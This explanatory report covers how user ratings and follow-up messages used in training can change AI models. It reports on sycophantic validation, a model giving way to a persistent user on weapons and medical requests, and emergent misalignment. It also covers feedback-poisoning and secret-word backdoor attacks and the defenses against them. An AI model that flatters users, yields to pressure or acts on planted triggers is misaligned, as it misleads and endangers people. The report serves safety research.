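The overall preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest when the user was right. But visitors to Chatbot Arena, who were judging replies to their own messages, clearly favored validation when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the kind of conversation in which a model can fuel someone's anger. The preference was also stronger among users who seemed unreceptive to disagreement. That group may include many angry people, although the study did not examine angry users separately.

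Other research casts doubt on whether ratings are the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example replies, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences between replies. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. SmolLM3's score on a test of social sycophancy rose from 41.2% to 76.6% after fine-tuning on example replies, then fell to 74.2% after preference training.

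These results apply to three training recipes and don't rule out a larger effect from a strong thumbs signal like OpenAI's. They suggest that a company that ignored every vote could still pass sycophancy on to its next model by training it to copy old replies. Automated judges can also affect sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness, it agreed inappropriately about three points more often than when the judges were told to suppress those qualities.

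### What an angry thumbs-down teaches

A thumbs-down counts against a reply regardless of what the user writes with it, even when the reply is a justified refusal. If the model refuses to explain how to get into a partner's phone without permission and the user gives that refusal a thumbs-down, training on the rating makes the model less likely to refuse the next person who asks.

There is good evidence that ordinary people dislike refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a user study, found that participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. How the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in whether participants found its behavior ethically appropriate, while the user's intent explained almost none. People with innocent and harmful purposes may therefore rate refusals similarly.

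Refusals also drive some people away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared cases where a model refused a request with cases where the same model answered a nearly identical one, using logs from 15 models. For about half of the models that could be measured precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The rest showed no clear effect. A company that rewarded continued use would therefore penalize some refusals even if nobody voted.

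Deleting abusive conversations would therefore leave most of this bias in place. Abusive messages are rare even on sites that attract provocation, so angry users would have to vote far more often than others to cast most of the thumbs-down votes on refusals. They may well do so, but no company has published the figures. Deletion would also discard sincere complaints like those in the BlenderBot 3 log. People who vote to corrupt a model are a separate problem.

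Someone who is already angry might also vote down a good answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress could shift paid raters' judgments in a similar way, but they have not yet tested this. If angry people voted down everything, their votes would lower all scores about equally and teach the model little about which replies to prefer.

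If the user was already abusive before the refusal, the model may learn to give way to abusive people in particular, rather than to anyone who makes a similar request. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a favorite color was enough of a cue for a model to learn to treat some users differently, and an insult is at least as clear a cue.

An angry user's thumbs-up may do more damage. Someone who is furious with a relative has good reason to approve of a reply that takes their side, and a toxicity filter might catch nothing in either the message or the reply. Training on such votes would make the model more likely to encourage other angry users, without making it ruder.

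## Feedback poisoning: votes cast to change a model

An angry user's vote is a sincere reaction, but some people may vote to change what a model tells everyone else, which is a form of data poisoning. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that one user with no special access could make a small model favor invented facts and insecure code with a few hundred votes. Such an attacker can be polite, so a filter for insults would not catch them.

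### Two hundred planted votes

The attacker in the study could only write prompts and rate replies, as any user can. The model wrote all the replies, so the attacker had to use prompts that sometimes produced a false reply, then upvote that reply.

Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained it with KTO, the method that Williams and colleagues had used with simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the standard experiment, they planted 200 of the 2,000 rated replies. The other 1,800 came from a public dataset and stood in for ordinary users' feedback.

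The researchers tested three kinds of planted content: claims about a nonexistent African animal called a wag, false financial headlines, and code that skipped a security check when connecting to a website. The table shows how often the trained model favored the planted content.

| Planted content | Chosen from two options | Written in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 65% (5% before training) | No effect with up to 2,000 planted votes |
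| False financial news | 80.7% (34% before training) | No effect with up to 2,000 planted votes |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

A model that picked at random would choose the planted option half the time, so the attack moved the model from firmly rejecting the false claim about the wag to mildly preferring it. After a weaker version of the attack, the model chose the planted option 51% of the time, so it no longer favored either answer.

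The open-ended results matter more, because people rarely offer a chatbot two answers to choose from. When the researchers asked what a wag was, the model answered as it had before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them planted, 16% of its open-ended answers contained planted content. An attack that requires half of all ratings is not a realistic threat to a large service.

Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes can strengthen something a model already does more easily than they can introduce a fact that contradicts its earlier training. This fits Shapira and colleagues' formula, in which training multiplies the probability of replies the model might already give.

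The attack was also weaker with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one marked as better, without a separate reward model. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable to those with KTO, but their figures for DPO are much lower, at 11% on two-option questions (relative to the untrained model) and 5% of open-ended answers.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferring a reply and writing it. After DPO training with 10% poisoned pairs, models' preference for the attacker's replies carried over only partly to what they wrote in response to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO trains a model to make one reply more likely relative to another. In a hypothetical example, training raises the probability of a false sentence from 1 to 2 in 10,000 and cuts that of the true alternative from 10 to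 0.5 in 10,000. The model now prefers the false sentence by four to one but still almost never writes it.

### Beliefs, habits and character

Hillel and colleagues measured changes in a model's beliefs, such as accepting that wags exist, and in one coding habit, skipping a security check. A change in character would show up in conversations unrelated to wags or code, for example as rudeness or dishonesty. Their check for wider effects was TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, on which scores barely moved. A developer who relied on such a test would miss the attack, and could also miss a change in character.

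Votes may change a model's belief about an obscure subject more easily than its disposition. In the financial news experiment, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted votes, not their share. With 100 planted votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues think this is because ordinary votes concern other matters and so don't counteract the planted ones.

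That explanation works for a wag because nobody else is voting on it. But courtesy plays some part in nearly every reply that people rate, so someone who wanted to make a model rude to everyone would be voting against almost all the other users.

### Earlier experiments with poisoned ratings

Older work on poisoned ratings fits this account. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated dishonest paid raters who wanted a model to obey harmful requests whenever a secret word appeared. The simulation used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights and about 42,500 human comparisons of replies.

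Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212) was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at picking the safer reply fell from 75% to 44%, which is below chance. But about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, had to be poisoned before the chatbot trained with the reward model reliably obeyed. When the attack covered only murder, 3% was enough, but the effect extended little to other subjects. Without the secret word, the chatbot remained safe.

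The extra stage appears to have protected the chatbot. Dishonest raters could mislabel the replies they saw, but the chatbot then wrote new replies, which the reward model scored. Rando and Tramèr also think this kind of training tolerates bad ratings because honest raters already disagree often.

DPO has no such stage. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025, first posted in 2024) found that DPO could be easier to poison than the older method. When they chose comparisons at random, they had to poison about 4 to 5% of them, much as with the older method. When they chose the most influential comparisons instead, poisoning 0.5% had a similar effect. On a five-point scale of harmfulness, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 with 0.5% chosen this way and 3.43 with 4% chosen at random.

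An ordinary user could hardly pick out the influential comparisons, because the researchers found them by first training a model on the clean data. Which comparisons were influential also depended on the model. Only 22% of the most influential comparisons for Mistral 7B were also among the most influential for Gemma 7B, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

The result most relevant to a model's character comes from a version of the attack that used no secret word and aimed to make the model more harmful to everyone. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to poison about 25% of the data even with well-chosen comparisons, and about 50% to get the same effect with randomly chosen ones. All the comparisons in their dataset were about harmlessness, so every honest rating worked directly against the attack.

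A conditional shift should therefore need far fewer votes than a general one. If attackers rewarded hostile replies only in conversations that contained insults, the insults could act like the secret word. But insults vary much more than a fixed string, and they were not used as a cue in any of these experiments.

### From the laboratory to a company's training

Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and trained open models on them, so they did not test a live service. They found that GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time when prompted, but they could not train it on the resulting votes. They acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

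The setup also assumes that a company trains its model directly on rated replies and keeps hundreds of similar ones from the same person. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a quite different practice at Meta, used for a series of 15 chatbot versions for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators' judgments were the main reward. The researchers concluded that models trained to predict users' reactions were too biased to serve as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. For example, users tended to give a thumbs-up to a final answer but not to an earlier clarifying question. The researchers used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help rank candidate replies for the chatbot to copy.

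Before training, Meta also removed prompts that were close in meaning to others and limited each chatbot character to 3% of the conversations. Nie and colleagues introduced these steps for variety and balance, but removing similar prompts would probably have eliminated many of 200 nearly identical questions about wags. Their safety filters would have been less useful, since a false claim about an imaginary animal looks harmless.

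Meta's earlier system, which rewarded replies for predicted heart reactions, relied more on users. Han and colleagues trained its reward model on 100,000 replies with hearts and 900,000 without. Two hundred planted hearts would make up 0.2% of the hearts, and the reward model's score was only one of three used to guide training. The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, which suggests that it had learned more about tone than about content. It would therefore be of little use for either spreading a false headline or catching one.

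A larger log therefore gives some protection by diluting planted votes, though it is hard to say how much. In the laboratory, diluting them with ordinary votes did little to stop the false headlines. A separate reward model seems to help more, because planted votes must first change its scores and those scores must then change the chatbot. A preference that many users share can still change the chatbot, as happened in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

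A limit on votes per user would also help against a lone attacker. If a company counted at most ten votes from each person on any one subject, only ten of an attacker's 200 planted votes would count. Getting all 200 counted would take 20 people working together, and the company could look for groups that voted alike.

### Defenses that discard or discount ratings

Planted ratings are hard to find afterwards. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters that had worked on image classifiers, and most failed. The best one caught about 60% of the well-chosen poisoned comparisons but missed most of the random ones. Code assistants that learn from programmers' reactions have a similar weakness, and *FDI* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2024) found existing defenses ineffective.

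Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, do not try to identify the dishonest ratings. They calculate how much damage each comparison could do if someone had reversed it. In a simplified class of models, reversing a comparison changes its contribution to training by

βv

Here v is the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two replies, and β is a setting of the training method. The size of this change doesn't depend on which reply the rater preferred, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which raters were honest. One version of the defense removes the K comparisons that could have the largest effect, where K is the largest number the developer thinks an attacker could have reversed. Another version keeps every comparison but gives less weight to those that could have the largest effect.

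They proved a limit on how far any attack within that budget can move training away from the course it would take on clean data. The limit includes the shift caused by the defense itself, which can occur even without an attack because the developer also discards honest comparisons. Removal worked best when the attacker had concentrated on the most influential comparisons.

The proof does not extend to full-sized language models, and the developer has to guess K. The proof also covers reversed labels on existing pairs of replies, whereas the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* wrote new prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need to add many. This is somewhat reassuring about general attacks, but less so about attacks on obscure subjects that nobody else is rating.

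### Organized attackers and scattered angry users

The main difference between angry users and an organized attacker is whether their votes push the model in the same direction. In a hypothetical example, 400 angry people each cast one vote that bears on whether a model should refuse a certain kind of request. If their anger has nothing to do with refusals, about half the votes will favor refusing and half will oppose it, with a typical margin of about 20 votes either way by chance. Forty people who all vote against refusals would produce a margin of 40, twice the typical chance margin, with a tenth as many people.

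Now suppose 60% of the angry users vote against refusals because a refusal made them angry. The count is 240 to 160. Most of the votes still cancel out, but the margin of 80 is twice the organized group's, even though nobody planned it.

If the number of angry users grew to 40,000, the margin due to chance would be about 200, enough to hide an organized group of 40. The shared preference would produce a margin of 8,000. A large service is therefore better protected against a small conspiracy on a matter that many people vote on, but not against a bias that its users share. On a subject that nobody else rates, the 40 organized votes would face no opposition.

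Some evidence suggests that scattered disagreement does little harm. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair of replies, then trained one reward model only on unanimous judgments and another on one randomly chosen judgment per pair. On a test with unanimous answers, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0% respectively, compared with 66.8% without this training. However, the annotators were neither angry nor dishonest, so the result shows only that ordinary disagreement can average out.

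Anger expressed in a conversation can also affect a reward model. Nie and colleagues found that reward models trained on users' reactions relied too much on the user's mood earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply. Such a model might give low scores to every reply after an insult. Like indiscriminate downvoting, this would teach the chatbot little about how to answer an angry person.

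Refusals are the most likely exception, because the heart reactions at Meta already counted against justified refusals. Neither troll detection nor a limit on votes per user would remove that bias if each voter was sincere and voted only once.

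## Learning from the user's next message: the 2026 WildChat experiments

Most users never vote on a reply, but many react to it in their next message. In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues published a way to train directly on those messages, without ratings, a reward model or annotators. They tried it on real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, including a random sample not filtered for quality. The trained models did slightly better on most tests of usefulness, but none of the tests measured how the hostile messages in the sample affected the models' character.

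### How the next message becomes a score

The model processes each logged reply twice. The first time, its context is the conversation up to the user's request. The second time, the context also contains the user's next message, with an instruction to use this "future user message" as a guide to answering. The model doesn't write a new answer. The researchers compare the two probabilities it gives to each token of the old one:

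A = log p(token | history, next message) − log p(token | history)

The history includes the earlier tokens of the reply. Training makes the token more likely after that history if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with a stronger effect the further A is from zero. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked for a more formal version of an email, and informal words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative values of A.

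Suppose the user's next message insults the model for a justified caution, as in the ibuprofen exchange. With invented numbers, the model gives the word "pharmacist" a probability of 0.10 at first, and 0.02 when its context includes "You useless machine". A is then log 0.02 − log 0.10, or about −1.6, so training discourages the word. If "ibuprofen" has a probability of 0.90 both times, its A is zero, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, but this penalty falls mainly on the advice to see a pharmacist.

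The retrained model has to answer before the user reacts, so it also becomes less likely to mention the pharmacist to polite users. The method can therefore turn behavior that a model shows only under abuse into its default.

Whether that happens depends on how the model responds to the insult. A model that keeps giving the same advice when insulted would give "pharmacist" about the same probability both times and learn almost nothing, whereas one that placates angry people would learn to drop the advice. The models that Guey and colleagues tested behaved very differently under abuse, so training on the same log could change one model considerably and another hardly at all.

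The instruction to treat the message as a guide also matters. If the message were an insult, a model that treated it as a forecast might instead favor answers that tend to provoke insults.

Repeated abuse should affect training less than the first outburst, because A measures only what the next message adds to the history. After four insults from a user, a fifth adds little information. This could limit the influence of persistently hostile people. In the comparison-site conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied, the odds that a message would be hostile were about 27 times as high if the previous one was hostile.

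Kleine Buening and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the method. Under assumptions that they call idealized, the average score of a whole reply y after a history x is

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Here r is how much this user values the reply, and Z is a normalizing term. The method would then push the model toward what that user wants, which is good if they want a more formal email but bad if they want the model to stop giving warnings.

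### Which replies attract insults

Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of the user's next message being hostile were about twice as high after a refusal and 56% higher after an apology, after adjusting for factors such as the reply's length and its place in the conversation. In absolute terms, their patterns for detecting hostility matched 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of other messages, though false positives inflate both figures.

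These are associations, and difficult conversations may produce both the apologies and the anger. They still suggest how insults in a log would change a model trained on users' next messages. Some of that change would be useful, since many of the apologies came without any fix. Fewer refusals would be more worrying, because many of the refused requests on such a site are for explicit material or attempts to get around the model's rules.

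### Results on real conversations

The main experiment used the WildFeedback dataset, which Shi, Wang and colleagues selected from WildChat for a different training method in *WildFeedback* (2024). They used GPT-4 to search 148,715 conversations for signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and of dissatisfaction, such as corrections or requests for a revision. GPT-4 labelled 27,711 user messages as dissatisfied and 8,186 as satisfied. Logged reactions are therefore mostly complaints, even when few of the people complaining are hostile.

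Kleine Buening and colleagues scored about 50,000 replies from the roughly 14,000 selected conversations that contained a follow-up message. For comparison, they also trained on 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
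| AlpacaEval 2.0 (answer quality) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (hard math and coding prompts) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations improved every score. Training on random conversations produced smaller gains and made the model slightly worse at hard math and coding prompts. Several of these differences are under one point and could be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that unfiltered conversations didn't seriously damage the model's usefulness.

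The results were similar for three other models. Two versions of Olmo3-7B improved a little. Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on the hard math and coding prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model can reliably interpret what users mean, which smaller models do less well.

The same logged replies did harm when the researchers used them as examples to copy. Plain fine-tuning on them cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its instruction-following score from 81.9 to 73.2, while training with the users' next messages raised the AlpacaEval score to 46.1. The gap between 18.9 and 46.1 overstates what the users' messages contributed, because weaker models wrote some of the replies and the next-message method doesn't train Qwen3-4B to imitate them. Training with each next message swapped for one from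 an unrelated conversation would help separate the effect of the messages from the effect of not imitating weaker models.

Jin and colleagues' rewriting method depended much more on filtering. Their model gained 17.7 points on standard tests with filters and 3.3 without. They trained it to prefer a whole rewritten reply, so a pointless or harmful request could produce a full training example. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, irrelevant messages have little effect on training, which may be why the random conversations did so little harm.

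### What the tests could not show

Kleine Buening and colleagues did not measure toxicity or character, or study hostile users as a group. Their closest measure was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Qwen3-8B's score on it stayed at about 37%. A model could become ruder, or quicker to give way to angry people, without any change in these scores.

The random sample probably contained a fair amount of hostility. Classifiers flagged about 10% of user messages in WildChat as toxic, so if the sample was typical, roughly 5,000 of its 50,000 follow-ups were toxic, though most of those would have been sexual. If insults and attempts to override the model's rules were as common as Zeng and colleagues estimate for the comparison site, the sample contained about 450 of them. This second estimate is rough because the two groups of users differ.

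A few hundred hostile messages evidently did not seriously damage the model. Training it again without them would help to show whether they changed how politely it responds. This would be easy by the standards of this field, since WildChat is public and the models are small.

### One user, and several users who share a model

The method can also update the model continuously, after each small batch of messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this on a model that summarized posts for a simulated user who wanted short, casual answers suitable for beginners. A judge given the user's preferences favored the trained model over the original more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. Each batch contained 16 interactions, so the model's weights were updated only about three times in the first 50.

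In another run, the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behavior. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that later feedback can undo what earlier feedback taught. But the simulated user asked for the exact opposite of what it had wanted before. If hostile users had made a model less careful about medicines, later users would rarely complain about a missing warning, because most wouldn't know it should have been there.

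Over 1,500 interactions, Qwen3-8B also learned three compatible user preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones. The simulated users in all these runs had preferences only about style, such as emojis, filler praise or long lists. The researchers told the judge to ignore factual accuracy, so the win rates don't show whether the answers stayed correct.

Real users would probably change a model more slowly than simulated ones. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared simulated feedback with real feedback from WildChat. They counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant and specific, identified a problem, and could be acted on. An insult such as "You useless machine" would fail at least two of these criteria. Feedback was fully usable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks and 50.4% of the real ones.

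If each person has a separate copy of the model, a hostile user mostly harms their own copy. The risk to others arises when people share the weights, as in the system Wang, Chen and colleagues built (*OpenClaw-RL*, 2026). It trains AI agents while people use them to carry out tasks on their computers. In their test, a simulated student, teaching assistant and teacher shared a model, which learned to satisfy each of them from the first reply after about 10 sessions on average. With a separate model for each user, this took about 15 sessions.

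The student wanted help with homework that would not look AI-written. Nobody was abusive, but a school might well object to that preference, and the model learned it as readily as it learned the teacher's wish for kind comments. The opening message in each session did not mention the preference, so the model had to learn to write this way unprompted. Other users who brought homework to the shared model would presumably have got the same disguised style.

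The system uses the next message in two ways. A judge model votes on whether the message shows that the previous reply was good, bad or neither, and the vote becomes a reward of 1, −1 or 0. If the message also contains a usable correction, the judge turns it into a hint, and training compares the token probabilities with and without that hint. An insult with no correction would probably still receive a −1, much like a thumbs-down.

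Wang and colleagues also cap the difference between the two log probabilities. In the shared-model test the cap was 1, so a drop in probability from 0.10 to 0.02 would count as −1 instead of −1.6. They added the cap to keep training stable, but it should also limit how much a single furious message can change the model. It would not stop many messages from shifting the model in the same direction. Their main experiments included no hostile users.

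### Separating complaints from attacks

Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users may reward evasive, misleading or rule-breaking answers, and that people could exploit continual personalization to steer a model toward unsafe behavior over time. The method alone cannot distinguish this feedback from benign feedback, and the two can have identical wording. For example, a user who writes "stop lecturing me" may have received a needless lecture or a necessary warning.

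The researchers suggest adding principles for acting on feedback to the prompt that contains the next message. One principle might be to keep safety advice even if the user objects. In the ibuprofen example, the model might then give "pharmacist" a probability of 0.10 both with and without the insult, which would reduce the penalty to zero. Such principles would be easy to add, but the researchers have not tested them, and this approach relies on the model following them even when the user is abusive.

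Shi and colleagues had tried something similar when they built WildFeedback. They acknowledged that feedback can be malicious, for instance when a user asks for unfiltered answers. They therefore instructed the models writing improved replies that "The response should be safe." They also used a moderation tool to remove some conversations, but wrote that these precautions were not foolproof. The instruction would not have protected Kleine Buening and colleagues' models, which were trained on the original replies rather than the improved ones.

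Li and colleagues instead try to separate the useful parts of a message from the rest. The model splits each message into separate points and sorts them by their relation to the original request. Some points are needed in any valid answer, such as a factual correction. Others are optional, such as a request for an analogy from cooking. The model learns nothing from the remaining points, which are ambiguous, irrelevant, contradictory or about a new task. With Qwen3-8B, 37.7% of the points in real users' messages fell into this last group.

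The model's default behavior is changed only by corrections that any valid answer would need. This training uses a version of Kleine Buening and colleagues' method with an added penalty for drifting from the original model. A second component learns when the optional requests apply. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, this approach raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while the method without sorting the feedback reached 49.6. The gain was modest on held-out requests from real users.

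A system like this should discard "You useless machine", which makes no point about the answer. "You useless machine, stop sending me to the pharmacist" is harder to handle. The system would discard the insult, but the objection to the pharmacist is specific, and the model has to classify it as a reasonable preference or as one that conflicts with a good answer. A model that already treats warnings to see a pharmacist as optional could misclassify it. Li and colleagues' main experiments measured answer quality and did not examine hostile users separately.

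### When someone else judges the reply

Some systems update their weights during a conversation by training on the user's messages, which researchers call test-time learning. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that updating the weights on hostile queries raised unsafe compliance by an average of 13 percentage points compared with identical sessions without updates.

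Training on hostile conversations can also make a model better at resisting pressure to break its rules. In *CLaaS* (2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B sets of rules to follow while another model, playing the user, tried over several turns to make it break them. The attacker adapted as its target improved. Before training, the model kept to the rules in 27.2% of cases. This rose to 75.2% after it trained on 100 of these scenarios as they came in, using a form of the same hindsight comparison. Two standard reinforcement learning methods reached 49.0% and 43.9%. Showing the model examples from earlier scenarios without changing its weights did not help, and it kept to the rules in 24.1% of cases.

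The 75.2% includes scenarios the model had already trained on. On new scenarios, its success rate averaged 61.2% during training, more than double the starting figure. The experiment involved rule-breaking, not insults, so it doesn't show whether the model became more or less courteous.

The attackers were designed to be hostile, but the model was trained on a separate checker's verdict about whether each reply followed the rules, not on the attackers' satisfaction. If a user tries to talk a model out of a rule, fails and sends an angry message, the checker counts the refusal as a success. Training on the angry message alone could count the refusal as a mistake.

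Such a checker is easy to build when the rules are explicit, but much harder when it must judge, for example, whether someone with a cold needed to be told about a pharmacist. Fallah and colleagues eventually want to replace their checker with signals from the model's surroundings, including text. If that text included the attackers' own messages, the system would need another way to keep attackers from grading the replies.

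## From bad replies to a changed character: emergent misalignment

A developer with no such checker may train the next model to copy the old one's replies. If hostile users have pressed the old model until its replies got worse, the new model could learn from those replies and behave worse with everyone. Experiments have found, mostly separately, that replies get worse under pressure and that training on a narrow set of bad replies can change a model broadly. But the bad replies in a typical log are probably rarer and more mixed than those in the experiments, and often of a different kind.

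### Replies under sustained pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a simulated user repeatedly press three open models for something harmful. The simulated user was a second copy of the model being tested, instructed to pursue the request, so neither side was more capable than the other. Each conversation opened with one of two requests, either for specialized medical advice or for information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

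In the short conversations, each side wrote two versions of every message, and the researchers followed all the branches until the model's sixth reply. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. The long conversations had no branches and ran to the model's 51st reply. There were 2,500 of them for each model and request. The table shows the percentage of safe replies.

| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
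|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The decline began around the model's second reply, at the third or fourth message after the opening request. Most of it had happened by the sixth message.

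As the long conversations went on, the classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe while the model's replies kept getting worse, so the user was not simply becoming more extreme. Salmani and Lewis suspect that a model's earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. That seems plausible, but a mild message such as "and what comes next?" can still continue a harmful request. They also acknowledge that the earlier conversation may have influenced how the classifier labelled later replies.

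The simulated user was persistent but not abusive, and insults may make replies worse in other ways. In Guey and colleagues' experiment, for instance, Claude Fable 5 mostly stopped working on the task. A log of hostile conversations could therefore contain useless replies as well as dangerous ones.

The decline seems to depend on the kind of conversation as well as its length. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) told seven models to play fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 exchanges. The models gradually lost the characters' style and background knowledge, and their answers to a personality test moved toward those they gave without a role. This happened faster when users asked for help with ordinary tasks than when they interviewed the character.

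As the characters faded, the models returned to their usual caution and refused more harmful requests. So a model tends to drift back toward its default behavior over a long ordinary conversation, whereas the persistent user in the other study pulled it away from that default.

This makes the model's default character especially important. A company can begin each conversation with an instruction to be patient, but the effect may wear off, just as an assigned role does. If training on bad replies had changed the default character, the change would tend to show in a long conversation.

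Luz de Araujo and colleagues note that their conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, so the figures for the sixth reply are a better guide to what a log of real conversations might contain than those for the 51st.

### What a model learns from insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that bad replies can teach a model much more than the mistakes they contain. Their training data paired 6,000 requests for Python code with answers that contained security flaws. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

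According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. It did not appear in models trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. It also did not appear when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

The educational version matters because the replies were still insecure and the main difference was what the user had asked for. A teacher might well write flawed code for a lesson on security, but someone who gives it to a person who needs a working program is either careless or malicious. The user's message is only context, but it affects what kind of character would write the reply, and that seems to affect how far the effects of training spread.

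Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested whether the effect was specific to code (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and answer each question correctly, obviously wrongly and subtly wrongly. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies with 44 prompts, most unrelated to the training subject.

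An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on each set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than training on insecure code did. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on the correct answers did not make the model broadly misaligned.

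Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which often read as a joke. Searching a log for shocking replies may therefore miss dangerous ones.

The rate of misaligned answers varies with the model, the training data and the strictness of the test. Turner et al. (described in Wang et al.) used the grading method from Betley et al. and found a rate of 40% in a 14-billion-parameter model, whose answers were nearly all still coherent.

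Rewarding a model for bad replies can have the same effect as training it to copy them. Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with an automated grader that gave high scores to wrong answers. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each, but it still became misaligned on unrelated questions. So if users consistently rated bad advice highly, as some simulated users did in Williams and colleagues' experiments, training on those ratings might make the model misaligned well beyond the subjects they had rated.

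### The toxic persona

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains these results in terms of personas, or types of people that a model can learn to act like. From books and the internet, a model learns to predict what helpful experts, sarcastic critics and criminals would say. Fine-tuning on bad advice could make the model more likely to act like a careless or malicious person in general, because such a person would give that advice. The model would then also say other things such a person would say.

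Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at a time. They found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the model was trained on wrong answers, then strengthened or weakened them one at a time to see what changed.

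The feature with the strongest effect was normally most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its activity also distinguished all the misaligned models they examined from the others. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

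Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features connected with being helpful. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) describes one such feature that is especially active at the start of an assistant's reply. When the researchers strengthened this feature in the misaligned models, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. But weakening it in the original model did little harm, so losing the helpful persona is probably not enough to make a model malicious.

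This feature was also more active when the model wrote as an assistant than when it wrote as a user. Training a model to copy its users might therefore weaken the feature, even if the users were polite, though OpenAI did not test this.

If the explanation is right, whether hostile users can change a model's character depends on what sort of person the model's replies to them suggest. An unhelpful or mistaken reply might suggest nothing worse than a tired assistant.

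### Giving in to users and deceiving them

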